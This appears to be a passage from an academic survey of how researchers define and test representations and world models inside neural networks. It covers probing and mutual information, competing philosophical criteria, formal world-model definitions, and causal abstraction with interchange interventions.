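Here *H*(*z*) is the entropy of *z*, which measures how uncertain its value is. It equals −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, summed over the probabilities *p* of the possible values of *z*. *H*(*z* | *R*) is the average uncertainty about *z* that remains once *R* is known. Both are measured in bits, and a fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit.

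Suppose that a small language model has to choose between "is" and "are" after phrases like "the man with the children". The verb must agree with the subject ("man"), not with the nearest noun ("children"). One internal state *R* is either low or high. The model prefers "is" when *R* is low and "are" when it is high. For 100 phrases, the values of *R* are:

| Subject | Nearest noun | Example | *R* low | *R* high |
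|---|---|---|---|---|
| singular | singular | the man with the child | 40 | 0 |
| singular | plural | the man with the children | 5 | 5 |
| plural | singular | the men with the child | 5 | 5 |
| plural | plural | the men with the children | 0 | 40 |

Half of the subjects are singular, so *H*(*z*) is 1 bit. When *R* is low, 45 of the 50 subjects are singular, which leaves an uncertainty of −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits. The uncertainty is the same when *R* is high. The mutual information between *R* and the subject's number is therefore about 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits.

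Real activations take too many values to count in a table, so researchers estimate mutual information with a probe. The usual measure of a probe's error, cross-entropy loss, is on average at least *H*(*z* | *R*), so subtracting the loss from *H*(*z*) gives a lower bound on the mutual information. In this example, a probe that is 90% confident in its answers has a loss of 0.47 bits and recovers the full 0.53 bits. A probe that gives the same answers with only 70% confidence has a loss of 0.64 bits and gives a lower bound of only 0.36 bits, so a poor probe can understate how much information *R* contains.

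Yetman's information condition requires only that the mutual information be above zero, which is very easy to meet. In a sample of 100 phrases, even a state unrelated to the subject would appear to carry about 0.007 bits of information on average, by chance. Harding instead requires the probe's loss to fall below some threshold.

The table also contains a disjunction problem. *R* matches the grammatical number of the nearest noun in 90 of 100 phrases, as often as it matches that of the subject, so it carries 0.53 bits about each. Measuring how well *R* correlates with either property therefore can't show which one it represents.

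An intervention can test whether the model uses *R*. A researcher sets *R* halfway between low and high for "the man with the child" and checks the probabilities for the next word. If "is" was much more likely than "are" before the change and the two are about equally likely after it, the model was using *R* to choose between singular and plural. But the result would be the same whether *R* stood for the subject's number or the nearest noun's.

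Harding's test for misrepresentation can show whether *R* represents the number of the subject or of the nearest noun, because the test depends on which outputs are correct. The model chooses the wrong verb for 10 of the phrases. Setting *R* to match the subject corrects all 10 verbs, while setting it to match the nearest noun leaves them wrong and makes 10 others wrong. Judged by grammar, *R* represents the subject's number and misrepresents it in 10 phrases.

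This comparison breaks one of Harding's rules, because any change to the single number *R* that alters what it indicates about the subject also alters what it indicates about the nearest noun. In a real network, with thousands of activations, a researcher could look for a change that alters what the state indicates about only one of the two. Harding accepts that if no such change exists, there may be no fact about which property the state represents.

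Yetman's conditions do not settle whether *R* represents the number of the subject or of the nearest noun. *R* carries information about the subject's number, later layers can exploit that information, and *R* causes the choice of verb. If the choice is also robust, for instance with rare nouns, *R* represents the subject's number. But the verb agrees with the nearest noun just as often, so the same argument would show that *R* represents the nearest noun's number. Yetman deliberately leaves open what determines the content of a representation.

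### Success or robust behaviour

The tie remains because Yetman rejects any link between representation and success. Imagine a driver who reads the map of Toronto upside down, with north on the map pointing south. This driver gets lost again and again because of the map. Yetman thinks it would be "obviously false" to say that a driver who reads it correctly has a map and this one does not. Success does not require an accurate map either. If a map shows only the highways correctly, a driver who stays on them will never notice the errors.

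The two lists give different results for a network whose later layers read *R* backwards, choosing "is" when *R* is high. This model would get only 10 verbs in 100 right. Setting *R* halfway removes the information and leaves the model guessing, so it would get about 50 right. Since removing the information improves the output, the state fails Harding's test for use. It can still meet all of Yetman's conditions, because the model's choices depend on *R* as reliably as they did before the reversal.

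Training would normally eliminate a network that uses accurate information to give wrong answers, but Cooney's 13 models are a less artificial example. They were trained to say the opposite of what they believe. These models represent the truth under Yetman's test as it stands, but under Harding's only if the task is redefined so that a false answer counts as a good output.

Yetman seems right that a state can represent something without helping the system to succeed, but this does not rule out a place for misrepresentation in the account. Yetman argues that representation and misrepresentation explain nothing on their own because their effects depend on how the system uses the state, but the same is true of any part of a mechanism. Once we know how the later layers of the original model use *R*, *R*'s wrong value explains the wrong verb in each of the 10 phrases. Explaining errors is one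 of Harding's main reasons for talking about representation.

### Whether the verdict depends on the task

Harding's verdicts are always relative to a particular task, and changing the task can change what a state counts as representing. Language models learn to predict what people write, and some writers make the verb agree with the nearest noun. If the task were to predict those writers' verbs, the test for misrepresentation would show that *R* represents the nearest noun's number.

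Yetman thinks that tying representation to tasks makes the concept less useful for explanation. A map of Toronto should help explain how its owner gets from Union Station to the Eaton Centre, and also between any other two points. Similarly, if *R* affects both the choice of "is" or "are" and the later choice of "it" or "they", a single claim about what *R* represents should cover both. Under Harding's criteria, a positive result for verbs implies nothing about pronouns, which have to be tested separately.

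However, Yetman's condition of robust behaviour brings back some of this dependence. BERT sometimes classified one sentence as following from another merely because it used the same words, which would make "the lawyer paid the doctor" follow from "the doctor paid the lawyer". The shortcut worked on common test sets and failed on one designed to expose it. Yetman accepts that whether such behaviour is robust depends on which environments a researcher wants to explain. The same is true of the grammar example, where the model is correct on 90% of all the phrases but only 50% of those in which the two nouns differ in number. A paper that reports a representation of grammatical number would therefore have to describe its test sentences under either account.

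### "Sufficient" and "necessary"

The lists also differ in what follows from failing them. Yetman presents the four conditions as jointly sufficient and takes no position on whether they are necessary. Meeting all four is therefore enough to show that a state is a representation, but failing one or more doesn't show that it isn't.

*The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) sets out three marks of what it calls content-manipulable representation. One is that the system's later operations are sensitive to what the state is about. A state must have all three marks to be a representation in this sense, though a state that lacks some of them may be one in a weaker sense.

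Harding describes the three criteria as building blocks for a theory. Harding does not consider them necessary or sufficient in general, because different philosophical accounts will adapt them differently, but adds in a footnote that language-processing researchers can in practice treat them as roughly necessary and sufficient.

| List | If a state passes every test | If a state fails one test |
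|---|---|---|
| Yetman's four conditions | it is a representation | no verdict |
| three marks in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, used only as necessary conditions | no verdict | it is not a content-manipulable representation |
| Harding's three criteria, used as a rule of thumb | it is a representation | it is not a representation |

Yetman does not always keep to this limit. Yetman argues that the map does not represent ink because the map plays no role in any behaviour related to ink, which treats the role condition as necessary. Yetman needs this stronger reading to answer Ramsey's complaint, because conditions that are only sufficient cannot rule out calling every intermediate state a representation. They also leave the status of *h*₂ in the lamp network undecided.

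Information theory uses "sufficient" in an unrelated sense. Baker and colleagues explain that a representation is sufficient for a task if it contains all the information in the input that is relevant to the task, and minimal if it contains nothing else. Yetman's "sufficient" describes the logic of a definition. A state can meet Yetman's conditions without being sufficient in the information-theoretic sense, and vice versa. In the grammar example, *R* may meet all of Yetman's conditions, but it holds only 0.53 of the 1 bit needed to choose the right verb every time. *h*₂ records only whether the lamp is lit, so it is both minimal and sufficient for the network's task, even though the network never uses it.

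## Formal definitions of a learned world model

Harding's and Yetman's criteria concern one internal state at a time and leave much to a researcher's judgement, such as whether a behaviour is robust. Two papers from 2025 instead define a learned world model with equations, and a network can meet either definition without meeting the other. Li and colleagues (2025) build on probing and look for a simplified picture of the world in a network's activations. Zhang, Chen and Chen (2025), in *When do Neural Networks Learn World Models?*, start from the process that generates the data and require a network to recover that process's hidden variables.

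### Two routes from the world to the model

Li and colleagues cut a network at an internal layer. The first part, *f*₁, turns an input from *X* into activations in *Z*, and the second part, *f*₂, turns the activations into an output in *Y*. The inputs come from a world *W* through an observation function α, such as a camera. A world model *M* is a simplified version of *W*. One function, φ₁, extracts it directly from the world, and another, the probe *g*, extracts it from the activations. For every state *w* of the world, the two must agree:

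φ₁(*w*) = *g*(*f*₁(α(*w*)))

In one example, a robot vacuum cleaner receives camera pictures of a living room, and *M* is the robot's position on a floor plan. The activations contain a world model if a probe on them gives the same position as a measurement in the room.

The main example is a network that Alec Radford and colleagues trained in 2017 to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. One of its neurons predicted whether a review was positive or negative as accurately as the best sentiment classifiers of the time. The table compares this "sentiment neuron" with a simpler case, modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock (9 + 5 = 2).

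| Symbol | Sentiment neuron | Addition on a 12-hour clock |
|---|---|---|
| *W*, the world | reviewers and their feelings | pairs of numbers *a* and *b* |
| α, observation | writing and collecting reviews | encoding the pair |
| *X*, input | the text so far | the encoded pair |
| *Y*, output | the next character | a score for each of the 12 answers |
| *M*, the model | the reviewer's sentiment | the sum's position on the clock face |
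| φ₁, from *W* to *M* | labels from human readers | adding *a* and *b* |
| *g*, from *Z* to *M* | the value of one neuron | a weighted sum of activations |

The sentiment example does not quite fit the definition. Human labellers see the review, not the reviewer's mind, so their labels also pass through *X*. If a seller pays someone to praise a broken kettle, the labellers and the neuron may agree on "positive" while the reviewer feels otherwise. Their agreement is evidence that the neuron models the sentiment a text expresses, which is a weaker claim than Li and colleagues' claim that it models the reviewer's "state of mind".

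Without limits on φ₁ and *g*, every network has a world model. For any neuron, we can let *g* be its value and define φ₁(*w*) as the value it takes when the network observes *w*. The two routes then agree by construction, and *M* is just "whatever makes this neuron respond". Li and colleagues therefore require both functions to come from classes of simple functions that the researcher specifies beforehand. The probe *g* might be linear, or read a single neuron. Limiting φ₁ is harder because nobody has a mathematical description of the world behind Amazon's reviews. In such cases they allow functions that people can interpret, which in practice means labels that a person can assign quickly.

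### Learned: not already in the input

If a simple function of the input already gives *M*, finding *M* in the activations reveals nothing about what the network computes. A world model therefore counts as "learned" only if no function *h*, from a class comparable to that of the probe *g*, satisfies *h*(*x*) = *g*(*f*₁(*x*)), where *x* is the input and *f*₁(*x*) is the activations.

The sentiment neuron passes easily because the comparison is weak. Its probe reads a single neuron, so the comparable function reads a single entry of the input, and one character cannot reveal the sentiment of a review. If the comparison allowed weighted word counts, it could sort many reviews by words such as "love" and "refund", and the neuron would have to do better than that to pass.

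Li and colleagues give two examples of structure that seems learned but is in the data from the start. The first is word co-occurrence. Directions in word vectors match relations such as that between a country and its capital. The raw counts of which words appear together already contain much of this structure, and simple linear projections of those counts come very close to the GloVe vectors. A network that received such counts as input could have a world model without having learned it. Li and colleagues therefore wanted more work done before anyone called Gurnee and Tegmark's map of cities learned, and Barenholtz later did some of that work using word-vector baselines.

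Taken literally, the condition is too strict for language models. A model receives each word as a long list with a 1 in that word's place and 0 everywhere else. A weighted sum of this list can assign any latitude to any word. Some linear function of the input therefore gives the right latitude for every place with a one-word name, so no map of these places could count as learned. Barenholtz's test avoids the problem because the probe has to predict places that were not in its training set. Li and colleagues recognise the general difficulty that linear functions on a larger space have more adjustable weights. They suggest passing the input through a random function into a space the size of *Z* and checking whether a probe does equally well there. The untrained network in the first Othello-GPT study served this purpose.

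Their second example is a system that changes over time. Suppose that a weight bounces on a spring, and a network that receives only a series of its heights turns out to encode its velocity as well. If the weight moves through an angle θ of its cycle between readings, its height *x* and its velocity *v* (in suitable units) satisfy

*x*ₜ₊₁ = *x*ₜ cos θ + *v*ₜ sin θ

so *v*ₜ = (*x*ₜ₊₁ − *x*ₜ cos θ) / sin θ. The velocity is a weighted sum of two readings, and a linear probe could have recovered it from the input. Floris Takens's reconstruction theorem extends the idea to far more complicated systems. If *n* numbers describe the state and an observer records only one quantity, a window of 2*n* + 1 successive readings normally contains a complete copy of the state, although the copy may be bent and stretched.

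Finding a copy of the world in a network's activations is not evidence of learning when the input readings already contain one. Finding a linear copy may be evidence, because the copy in the readings can be nonlinear. A linear probe can then fail on the readings but succeed on the activations, in which case the network has learned a world model by the linear standard.

The condition also seems to assume that a network keeps whatever is easy to read from its input. Vakalis (2026), in *What a World Model Represents Is Three Questions*, tested networks on images that showed four hidden variables next to a more conspicuous distraction. A linear function of the image recovered the variables with an R² of about 0.85. The R² from a network's internal state was only 0.10 when the network was trained to predict a single number, and 0.765 when the target covered all four variables. Training affected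 what the second network represented, but a linear version of the condition would probably not count its model as learned.

### Emergent: not forced by the output

A network trained to label reviews as positive or negative must compute sentiment somewhere, so finding sentiment in its activations is unsurprising. Li and colleagues call a world model "emergent" only if no simple function of the network's output recovers it. Formally, no simple *h* satisfies *h*(*f*₂(*z*)) = *g*(*z*), where *z* is the activations, *f*₂(*z*) is the output and *g*(*z*) is the world model. They do not mean that it appears suddenly during training, another common use of the word.

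The sentiment neuron meets this condition because the network outputs only a prediction of the next character. Othello-GPT also meets it because the legal moves alone do not determine the board.

### Causal, complete and local

None of these conditions requires the network to use *M*. For a "causal" world model, the researcher picks an aspect *A* of the output, such as whether the generated text sounds positive, and a function *h* that measures it. The model must then predict that aspect through some function φ₂:

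*h*(*f*₂(*z*)) = φ₂(*g*(*z*))

The measured aspect must also vary, since any model can predict a constant. Radford and colleagues tested the sentiment neuron by fixing its value while the network wrote reviews. At 0 the reviews came out negative, and at 1 they came out positive. (A later paper questioned how much the neuron contributes to prediction, but Li and colleagues found its results unclear.)

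The equation means little unless the researcher specifies which activations it covers. In the lamp network, the output does not depend on *h*₂. If *g* reads *h*₂, the equation still holds for every input, because *h*₂ always equals the output. It fails only for combinations that no input produces, such as *h*₁ = 1 and *h*₂ = 0. Li and colleagues remark late in their paper that it makes sense to test causality on such activations, but it is essential, because otherwise the condition only establishes a correlation. Requiring the equation to hold for all possible activations would be too strict, however, since extreme values elsewhere in the network would probably turn the reviews into gibberish regardless of the sentiment neuron's value.

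A "causally complete" model determines the whole output, so that *f*₂(*z*) = φ₂(*g*(*z*)). Li and colleagues doubt that anyone will find one in ChatGPT, but think it possible for networks trained on modular addition. Suppose that such a network stores the sum *s* as a point on a clock face, (cos 30*s*°, sin 30*s*°), and scores each possible answer *c* by

*y*_c = cos 30(*s* − *c*)° = cos 30*s*° cos 30*c*° + sin 30*s*° sin 30*c*°

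The model is complete because the right answer gets the highest score and the two coordinates of the point determine all 12 scores. It is not emergent, because the coordinates are easy to compute from the scores. Multiplying each score by cos 30*c*°, adding the results and dividing by 6 gives cos 30*s*°, and the same method with sines gives the other coordinate. A complete model can be emergent only if the step from *M* to the output loses information or is hard to reverse.

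The last term, "local", makes the definition looser. A local world model has to work only for part of the world, *W*′. For example, the evidence that a language model tracks the contents of beakers comes from stories about beakers and doesn't show how the model processes other text. Similarly, the evidence about the sentiment neuron supports a claim only about reviews. Li and colleagues suspect that local models are the most anyone will find in general-purpose systems. But they set no minimum size for *W*′. If it contains only two situations, almost any neuron that responds differently to them will qualify.

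### Choices left to the researcher

Li and colleagues concede that "human-interpretable" is vague. People know roughly what "grammatical" and "socially toxic" mean, but would struggle to define either as a function. A causal test has a similar problem, because almost any network can be made to match almost any algorithm if the maps between them are unrestricted.

Real networks satisfy the equations only approximately, and Li and colleagues let context determine how close the fit must be. They are willing to accept a probe that does significantly better than chance, with the caveat that the network may combine a world model with other heuristics. But a lenient threshold makes it easier to find a world model and harder to show that the network learned it. In Barenholtz's comparison for city coordinates, both Llama-2-7B and the best word vectors would count as having a map at an R² threshold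 of 0.5, which suggests that the map was in the data. At a threshold of 0.8, only Llama-2-7B would count as having one.

The definition also had to cover the first Othello-GPT experiments, which Li led. *Z* should be a complete cut through the network, which in a transformer means the activations for every item in the sequence at one layer. The experimenters edited the activations for only the last item, but at several layers in turn. Li and colleagues interpret this as a series of edits to different cuts, each with its own version of the board. Editing only one layer had a weaker effect, probably because the activations for the other items still carried information about the old board to later layers.

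The largest omission from Li and colleagues' definition is the effects of actions, which they leave to future work. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) requires a world model to have a state that changes over time and reflects the consequences of an agent's actions. This requirement excludes representations of a single moment.

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, express a similar requirement as another pair of routes that must agree. Let *r* turn a state *s* of the environment into activations, let *F* be the environment's true rule of change, and let *F̂* be the network's learned version. For every action *a*, a "faithful" model satisfies

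*F̂*(*r*(*s*), *a*) = *r*(*F*(*s*, *a*))

Predicting from the activations must give the same result as taking the action and then encoding the new state. Different states must also have different activations under *r*, whereas the *M* of Li and colleagues can leave out most of the world.

Probes cannot detect violations of this equation. In one test, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider gave a model the exact state of a simulated pole balanced on a cart and added noise only to its predictions. Probes still had an R² of 1, while the predictions and the agent's performance got worse. They then tested three published systems on simple control tasks and found none faithful, although two could earn high rewards. *A Calibrated Test of Internal Action Maps* (2026) also treats decodability as a separate claim. Once a state is decodable, the paper tests for causal use and for an internal rule for each action,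 and neither implies the other.

### World models as recovered hidden variables

Zhang and colleagues assume that hidden variables *v* = (*v*₁, …, *v*_d) generate each observation through an invertible, non-linear function, *x* = ψ(*v*). For an image, the variables might be the positions and colours of objects. A representation Φ learns the world model "up to" a class of transformations if some *T* in that class satisfies

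Φ(*x*) = *T*(*v*)

for every observation. In the blog post *What is the "Correct" Definition of World Modeling?*, Zhang summarises this by calling a world model an "inverse" of real observations. The definition allows *T* because good representations are rarely unique, just as people can express the same ideas in different languages. *T* has to be simple for the same reason as *g* in the other definition, since an arbitrary transformation would let almost any representation qualify.

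Hidden variables such as *v* are identifiable if the observed data determine them up to the allowed transformations. In general, the data do not. Suppose that *v*₁ and *v*₂ are independent and have standard normal distributions. Then (*v*₁ + *v*₂)/√2 and (*v*₁ − *v*₂)/√2 are also independent and have the same distributions. A theory in which the second pair generates the data fits every observation exactly as well as the true theory. The same problem arises for independent variables with other distributions, because one can convert them to standard normal variables, rotate them and convert them back.

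Zhang and colleagues look for the missing information in trained networks' tendency to learn simple functions. They write every variable as bits with values of +1 or −1, so that any function is a weighted sum of products of bits. They measure a function's complexity by its degree, which is the number of bits in the longest product. For instance, the larger of two bits is ½ + ½*x*₁ + ½*x*₂ − ½*x*₁*x*₂, which has degree 2. If a network computes an answer directly, they count the degree of that function, and if it first computes a representation, they count the degrees of both steps.

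For a single task, the direct solution is provably never more complex than one that recovers the hidden variables, so a preference for simplicity does not favor recovering them. With many tasks, a shared representation counts only once toward the total complexity, adding at most *d*² for *d* hidden variables. With 10 hidden variables, the representation lowers the total if it reduces the degree of more than 50 tasks by two each.

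This does not determine which representation the network will learn. If all possible tasks are equally common, every representation that keeps the necessary information gives the same average difficulty, because each makes some tasks easier and others harder. If tasks that are simple in terms of the hidden variables are even slightly more common, the solution with the lowest average difficulty recovers those variables exactly, apart from their order and signs. The guarantee assumes perfect minimisation over an unlimited number of tasks, and does not show that ordinary training finds this solution.

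Vakalis's experiments partly support this account. Networks trained to predict one, two, three or four independent combinations of the hidden variables retained exactly that many. Zhang and colleagues offer next-token prediction as a natural example of learning many tasks at once, but a network trained on it did not learn another variable, which could be inferred only from statistics over a whole episode. Tracking that variable would have reduced the loss by only about 0.3%. When Vakalis added a target that required it, the network learned it.

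Zhang and colleagues also prove that recovering the hidden variables can improve performance on data unlike the training data. They consider training data in which only a few of the hidden bits are ever −1, and tests in which any number can be. On certain tasks, the simplest direct solution does worse on these tests than always answering 0, while a solution based on the recovered variables makes no errors. This holds only for tasks that the hidden variables make much simpler. Other tasks, such as predicting the brightness of one pixel, may become harder.

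### Which variables are the true ones

The guarantee holds only if some tasks have a hidden variable as their correct answer. Zhang and colleagues show why with a three-variable counterexample, which has the same form as the choice of labels in Othello. In Othello terms, *v*₁ is the player to move, and *v*₂ and *v*₃ are the colours of two discs. The alternative description keeps *v*₁ but replaces the two colours with *v*₁*v*₂ and *v*₁*v*₃, which indicate whether each disc is "mine" or "yours".

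| Question | Degree using colours | Degree using "mine" and "yours" |
|---|---|---|
| Who is to move? | 1 | 1 |
| What colour is the first disc? | 1 | 2 |
| What colour is the second disc? | 1 | 2 |
| Is the first disc mine? | 2 | 1 |
| Is the second disc mine? | 2 | 1 |
| Do the two discs match? | 2 | 2 |
| What is the product of all three variables? | 3 | 3 |

If the training tasks include every function up to degree 2, or every function up to degree 3, they are equally simple on average whether the discs are described by colour or as "mine" and "yours". Adding tasks of degree 1, such as naming a disc's colour, favours the colour description, because the theorem assumes that colours are the true variables and the tasks are drawn accordingly. If it assumed that "mine" and "yours" were the true variables, the same argument would favour them, so the theorem recovers the description in which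 the training tasks are simple.

This fits Othello-GPT well, since the rules of the game are naturally stated in terms of "mine" and "yours". It also means that the definition can't be used to judge the network until someone specifies the hidden variables. If linear transformations are allowed, a code for "mine" and "yours" recovers the world when those are the hidden variables, but not when the hidden variables are the colours.

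Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Ontic State Recovery Through Prediction*, avoid the choice by defining a state as the complete set of answers that a system would give to a fixed list of questions. The two descriptions of the board then count as the same state. The researchers prove that accurate prediction leads to recovery only if the predicted answers are enough to distinguish the states. But they drop the limit on complexity that both 2025 papers require. Their decoder can be any function, so it could recover the board perfectly from a plain list of Othello moves.

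Zheng, Feng and colleagues (2026) raise two objections in *From Generalist to Specialist Representation*. The first is that the restriction to bits may be too narrow. Zhang and colleagues had argued that it loses no generality because computers store everything as bits. However, the degree of a function depends on the code. Standard binary and Gray code, two common ways of writing numbers in bits, differ by products of bits, much like the two descriptions of the discs, so a function that is simple in one can be complicated in the other. The second objection is that recovering every hidden variable is often unnecessary. For example, a self-driving car needs the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles but not their colours. Zheng, Feng and colleagues therefore prove a result about separating the variables relevant to a task from the rest.

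### Linear recovery and mixed variables

*When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero, 2026) defines a world model as a representation that recovers continuous variables linearly. LeJEPA is a training method that produces similar activations for two related observations, such as neighbouring video frames, while keeping the overall distribution of activations Gaussian (bell-shaped).

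If the hidden variables are also independent and Gaussian, and each has a correlation of ρ between the two observations, the best possible network recovers them up to a rotation. The proof splits the variance of each activation into a linear share *w*₁, a quadratic share *w*₂ and so on. The activation's correlation between the two observations is then

*w*₁ρ + *w*₂ρ² + *w*₃ρ³ + … ≤ ρ

Because ρ is below 1, any non-linear part of the representation lowers the correlation, so only a linear representation reaches the maximum. Klindt and colleagues also prove that, among the worlds they consider, the guarantee holds only for Gaussian variables. In an experiment with a simulated two-jointed arm, linear recovery of the joint angles reached an R² of 0.95 when the angles were Gaussian, but never exceeded 0.5 when the pictures came from an agent using the arm to reach targets. Whether the method learns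 a world model of the arm therefore depends on how the arm moved in the training data.

A rotation can still mix the variables. In *DSReg*, Zheng, Klindt and colleagues (2026) give the example of a household robot that has to slide a cup without moving a nearby knife. If one activation combines the two positions, changing it to move the cup can also move the knife. They therefore require each activation to match a single variable, up to its sign, and prove that this is achievable if no two variables affect the same set of observed quantities and their effects do not cancel out. A linear probe cannot check this stricter standard, because it can undo any rotation and so scores the same whether or not the variables are mixed.

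### Systems on which the 2025 definitions disagree

The sentiment neuron meets Li and colleagues' definition but not Zhang and colleagues'. Zhang and colleagues require the hidden variables to determine the whole observation, and a reviewer's sentiment does not determine every word of the review. Li and colleagues allow *M* to be any simple aspect of the world, so recovering sentiment alone is enough.

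The opposite case can arise with a sensor that gives three readings: the hidden variables *v*₁ and *v*₂, each +1 or −1, and their product. Suppose a network copies the first two readings into its activations. By Zhang and colleagues' definition, it has learned a world model, because the sensor's function is invertible and non-linear and the activations equal the hidden variables exactly. By Li and colleagues' definition, it has not learned one, because the same values can be read directly from the input.

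The definitions also conflict over the networks in Zhang and colleagues' main theorem. The theorem requires tasks whose answer is a hidden variable, and with an unlimited number of tasks, every hidden variable appears among the outputs. A simple function can then recover all of them from the output, so the world model is not emergent by Li and colleagues' definition. Zhang and colleagues call the requirement a limitation and conjecture that it is unnecessary in many cases, because counterexamples seem to become rarer as the number of variables grows. They have not proved this, so their guarantee covers only networks whose world model Li and colleagues would regard as forced by the task.

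## Whether causal intervention tests can settle the matter

Harding's test for use, Yetman's role condition and the "causal" condition in Li and colleagues' definition all rely on interventions. But researchers still have to decide which change to the activations counts as changing, say, whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural. Without limits on that choice, almost any network passes the test for implementing almost any algorithm.

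### Causal abstraction

Causal abstraction is the most developed theory of causal intervention tests. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) present it as a theoretical foundation for interpretability. Researchers use it to test the claim that a network carries out a simpler algorithm, by making matching interventions on the network and the algorithm and checking whether the effects match.

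Consider an algorithm that adds three numbers in two steps, first *s* = *a* + *b* and then *y* = *s* + *c*. Suppose that a network trained on the same task ends up with two hidden units:

*h*₁ = 2*a* + 2*b* + 3*c*

*h*₂ = *a* + *b* + 2*c*

Its output, *h*₁ − *h*₂, is always correct. Neither unit holds *a* + *b*, but the two together determine it, since *s* = 2*h*₁ − 3*h*₂ and *c* = 2*h*₂ − *h*₁. These two equations form an alignment map, which converts the network's activations into the algorithm's variables and back.

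An interchange intervention copies an intermediate state from a run on one input (the source) into a run on another (the base). Let the base be 1, 2, 3 and the source 4, 5, 6. In the algorithm, copying the intermediate sum replaces 3 with 9, so the output becomes 9 + 3 = 12. The network should give the same answer:

| Run | *h*₁ | *h*₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| base, no intervention | 15 | 9 | 6 |
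| source, no intervention | 36 | 21 | 15 |
| base with the source's *h*₁ | 36 | 9 | 27 |
| base with the source's *h*₂ | 15 | 21 | −6 |
| base with the source's *a* + *b*, copied through the alignment map | 27 | 15 | 12 |

Copying single units gives a meaningless output, but copying through the map gives 12. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of pairs of base and source inputs for which the network's output after the intervention matches the algorithm's. In this example, copying through the map gives an accuracy of 100%.

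Nobody can derive the map from a real network's equations, so a method called distributed alignment search learns it. The method usually restricts the map to rotations of the activation space, and adjusts the rotation to make the network's outputs after interventions match the algorithm's as often as possible.

The test can rule out a wrong hypothesis. Suppose the hypothesis is that the network first adds *b* and *c*. Copying that sum from the source (5 + 6 = 11) should then give 12 when the base is 1, 2, 3 and 13 when it is 2, 1, 3. But the network's activations are identical for these two bases, so its outputs after the intervention must also be identical, and no map can produce both 12 and 13.

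### The non-linear representation dilemma

The proposal about *b* + *c* fails only because the network has thrown away information. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if a network keeps all the information about its input, and the alignment map can be any invertible function, then the network can be mapped perfectly to any algorithm for its task. The full assumptions are:

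- The possible inputs can be numbered, as all finite texts can.
- No two inputs produce the same activations at any layer.
- At every layer, some activations lead to each possible output.
- The algorithm's steps fit into the network in the right order, with at least one neuron left over in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

A network that keeps *a*, *b* and *c* separate until its last layer and then adds all three at once illustrates how the proof works. Each input produces a unique pattern of activations, so an unrestricted map can act as a giant lookup table that identifies the input from its pattern, computes *a* + *b* and writes the result into one coordinate. The remaining coordinates keep everything else about the input. When a researcher replaces the coordinate's value with 9, the map can convert the edited coordinates back into activations that make the last layer output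 12. The third assumption guarantees that such activations exist. The full proof repeats this construction layer by layer. The same construction would work equally well for *b* + *c*, because the map itself computes the sum. The network only has to produce a distinct pattern for each input and be able to output each answer.

Sutter and colleagues then trained non-linear maps to see whether this happens in practice. In one task, the network was given two pairs of objects and had to say whether both pairs match or neither does. With rotations, accuracy fell sharply at the network's third layer, which would normally suggest that the intermediate variables are no longer there. With non-linear maps, accuracy did not fall at that layer. The most complex map still scored over 80% on this yes-or-no task when the network had random weights.

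The other task used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should end with "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one intermediate variable, the order in which the names appear. Of the four sizes of Pythia language model tested, from 31 million to 410 million parameters, only the two largest learned the task. Yet non-linear maps reached 100% accuracy on untrained models of every size. Since those models had learned nothing, the perfect scores can only come from training the maps. This result goes beyond the theorem, which doesn't cover models that fail to solve the task.

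However, the maps had low accuracy when the test sentences used names that were not in their training data. In the first task, no map did much better than 50% for an algorithm that copies the first object before computing the answer, although the theorem suggests that a perfect map exists.

The obvious remedy is to allow only linear maps, but these would miss anything that a network encodes non-linearly. Small recurrent networks, for example, can store a sequence by encoding each symbol as a direction and its position as the size of the activation. It is unclear how often language models do something similar, partly because researchers disagree about what counts as linear. Some models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which Sutter and colleagues cite as a non-linear representation. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, classify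 the same finding as a multidimensional linear feature, and say that no large pretrained language model is known to encode a causal variable non-linearly.

The dilemma in the title of Sutter and colleagues' paper is that a test restricted to linear maps may miss real structure, while a test with no restriction is uninformative. In the largest Pythia model, the accuracy of linear maps rose roughly in step with the model's ability during training, while the most complex map was nearly perfect from the start. Sutter and colleagues take this as intuitive support for linear maps in this case, but admit that they cannot justify the intuition formally. Probes had the same problem, and Hewitt and Liang introduced control tasks as one response.

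### Implementation without explanation

Philosophers met a similar problem decades earlier. Hilary Putnam (1988) and John Searle (1992) argued that if running a program only requires some mapping from physical states to program states, then almost any physical system runs almost any program. A common reply was that the mapping must also preserve cause and effect, but the 2025 theorem shows that this requirement is not enough.

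Geiger and colleagues define implementation relative to a class of permitted maps between a network and an algorithm. They grant that if every map is permitted, nearly every network implements every algorithm that solves its task. They do not find this absurd, because whoever has the map can make the network behave as the algorithm predicts. They think a claim of implementation can be true without explaining anything.

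Geiger and colleagues discuss a circuit that checks whether two pairs of inputs both match or both differ. One unit computes the answer directly from all four inputs and sends it to the output. Another records whether the first pair matches, but the rest of the circuit doesn't use it, just as the lamp network doesn't use *h*₂. Comparing the two units reveals whether the second pair matches, so a simple recoding yields both intermediate variables of the two-step algorithm that checks each pair and then compares the results. But to intervene on the "first pair" variable, a researcher has to replace the rule the circuit uses to compute its answer. Geiger and colleagues say the circuit implements the algorithm in their minimal sense, but they understand why someone would refuse to explain the circuit's success by that algorithm.

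They argue that a good explanation should also predict what a system will do with new inputs or after further training. If a child uses the two-step algorithm to compare pairs of shapes with pairs of faces, the child should also manage pairs of arrows. This standard counts against the non-linear maps that failed on new names. By contrast, they cite work in which linear maps helped predict whether a model would handle variants of a task, such as prices in Turkish lira instead of Canadian dollars.

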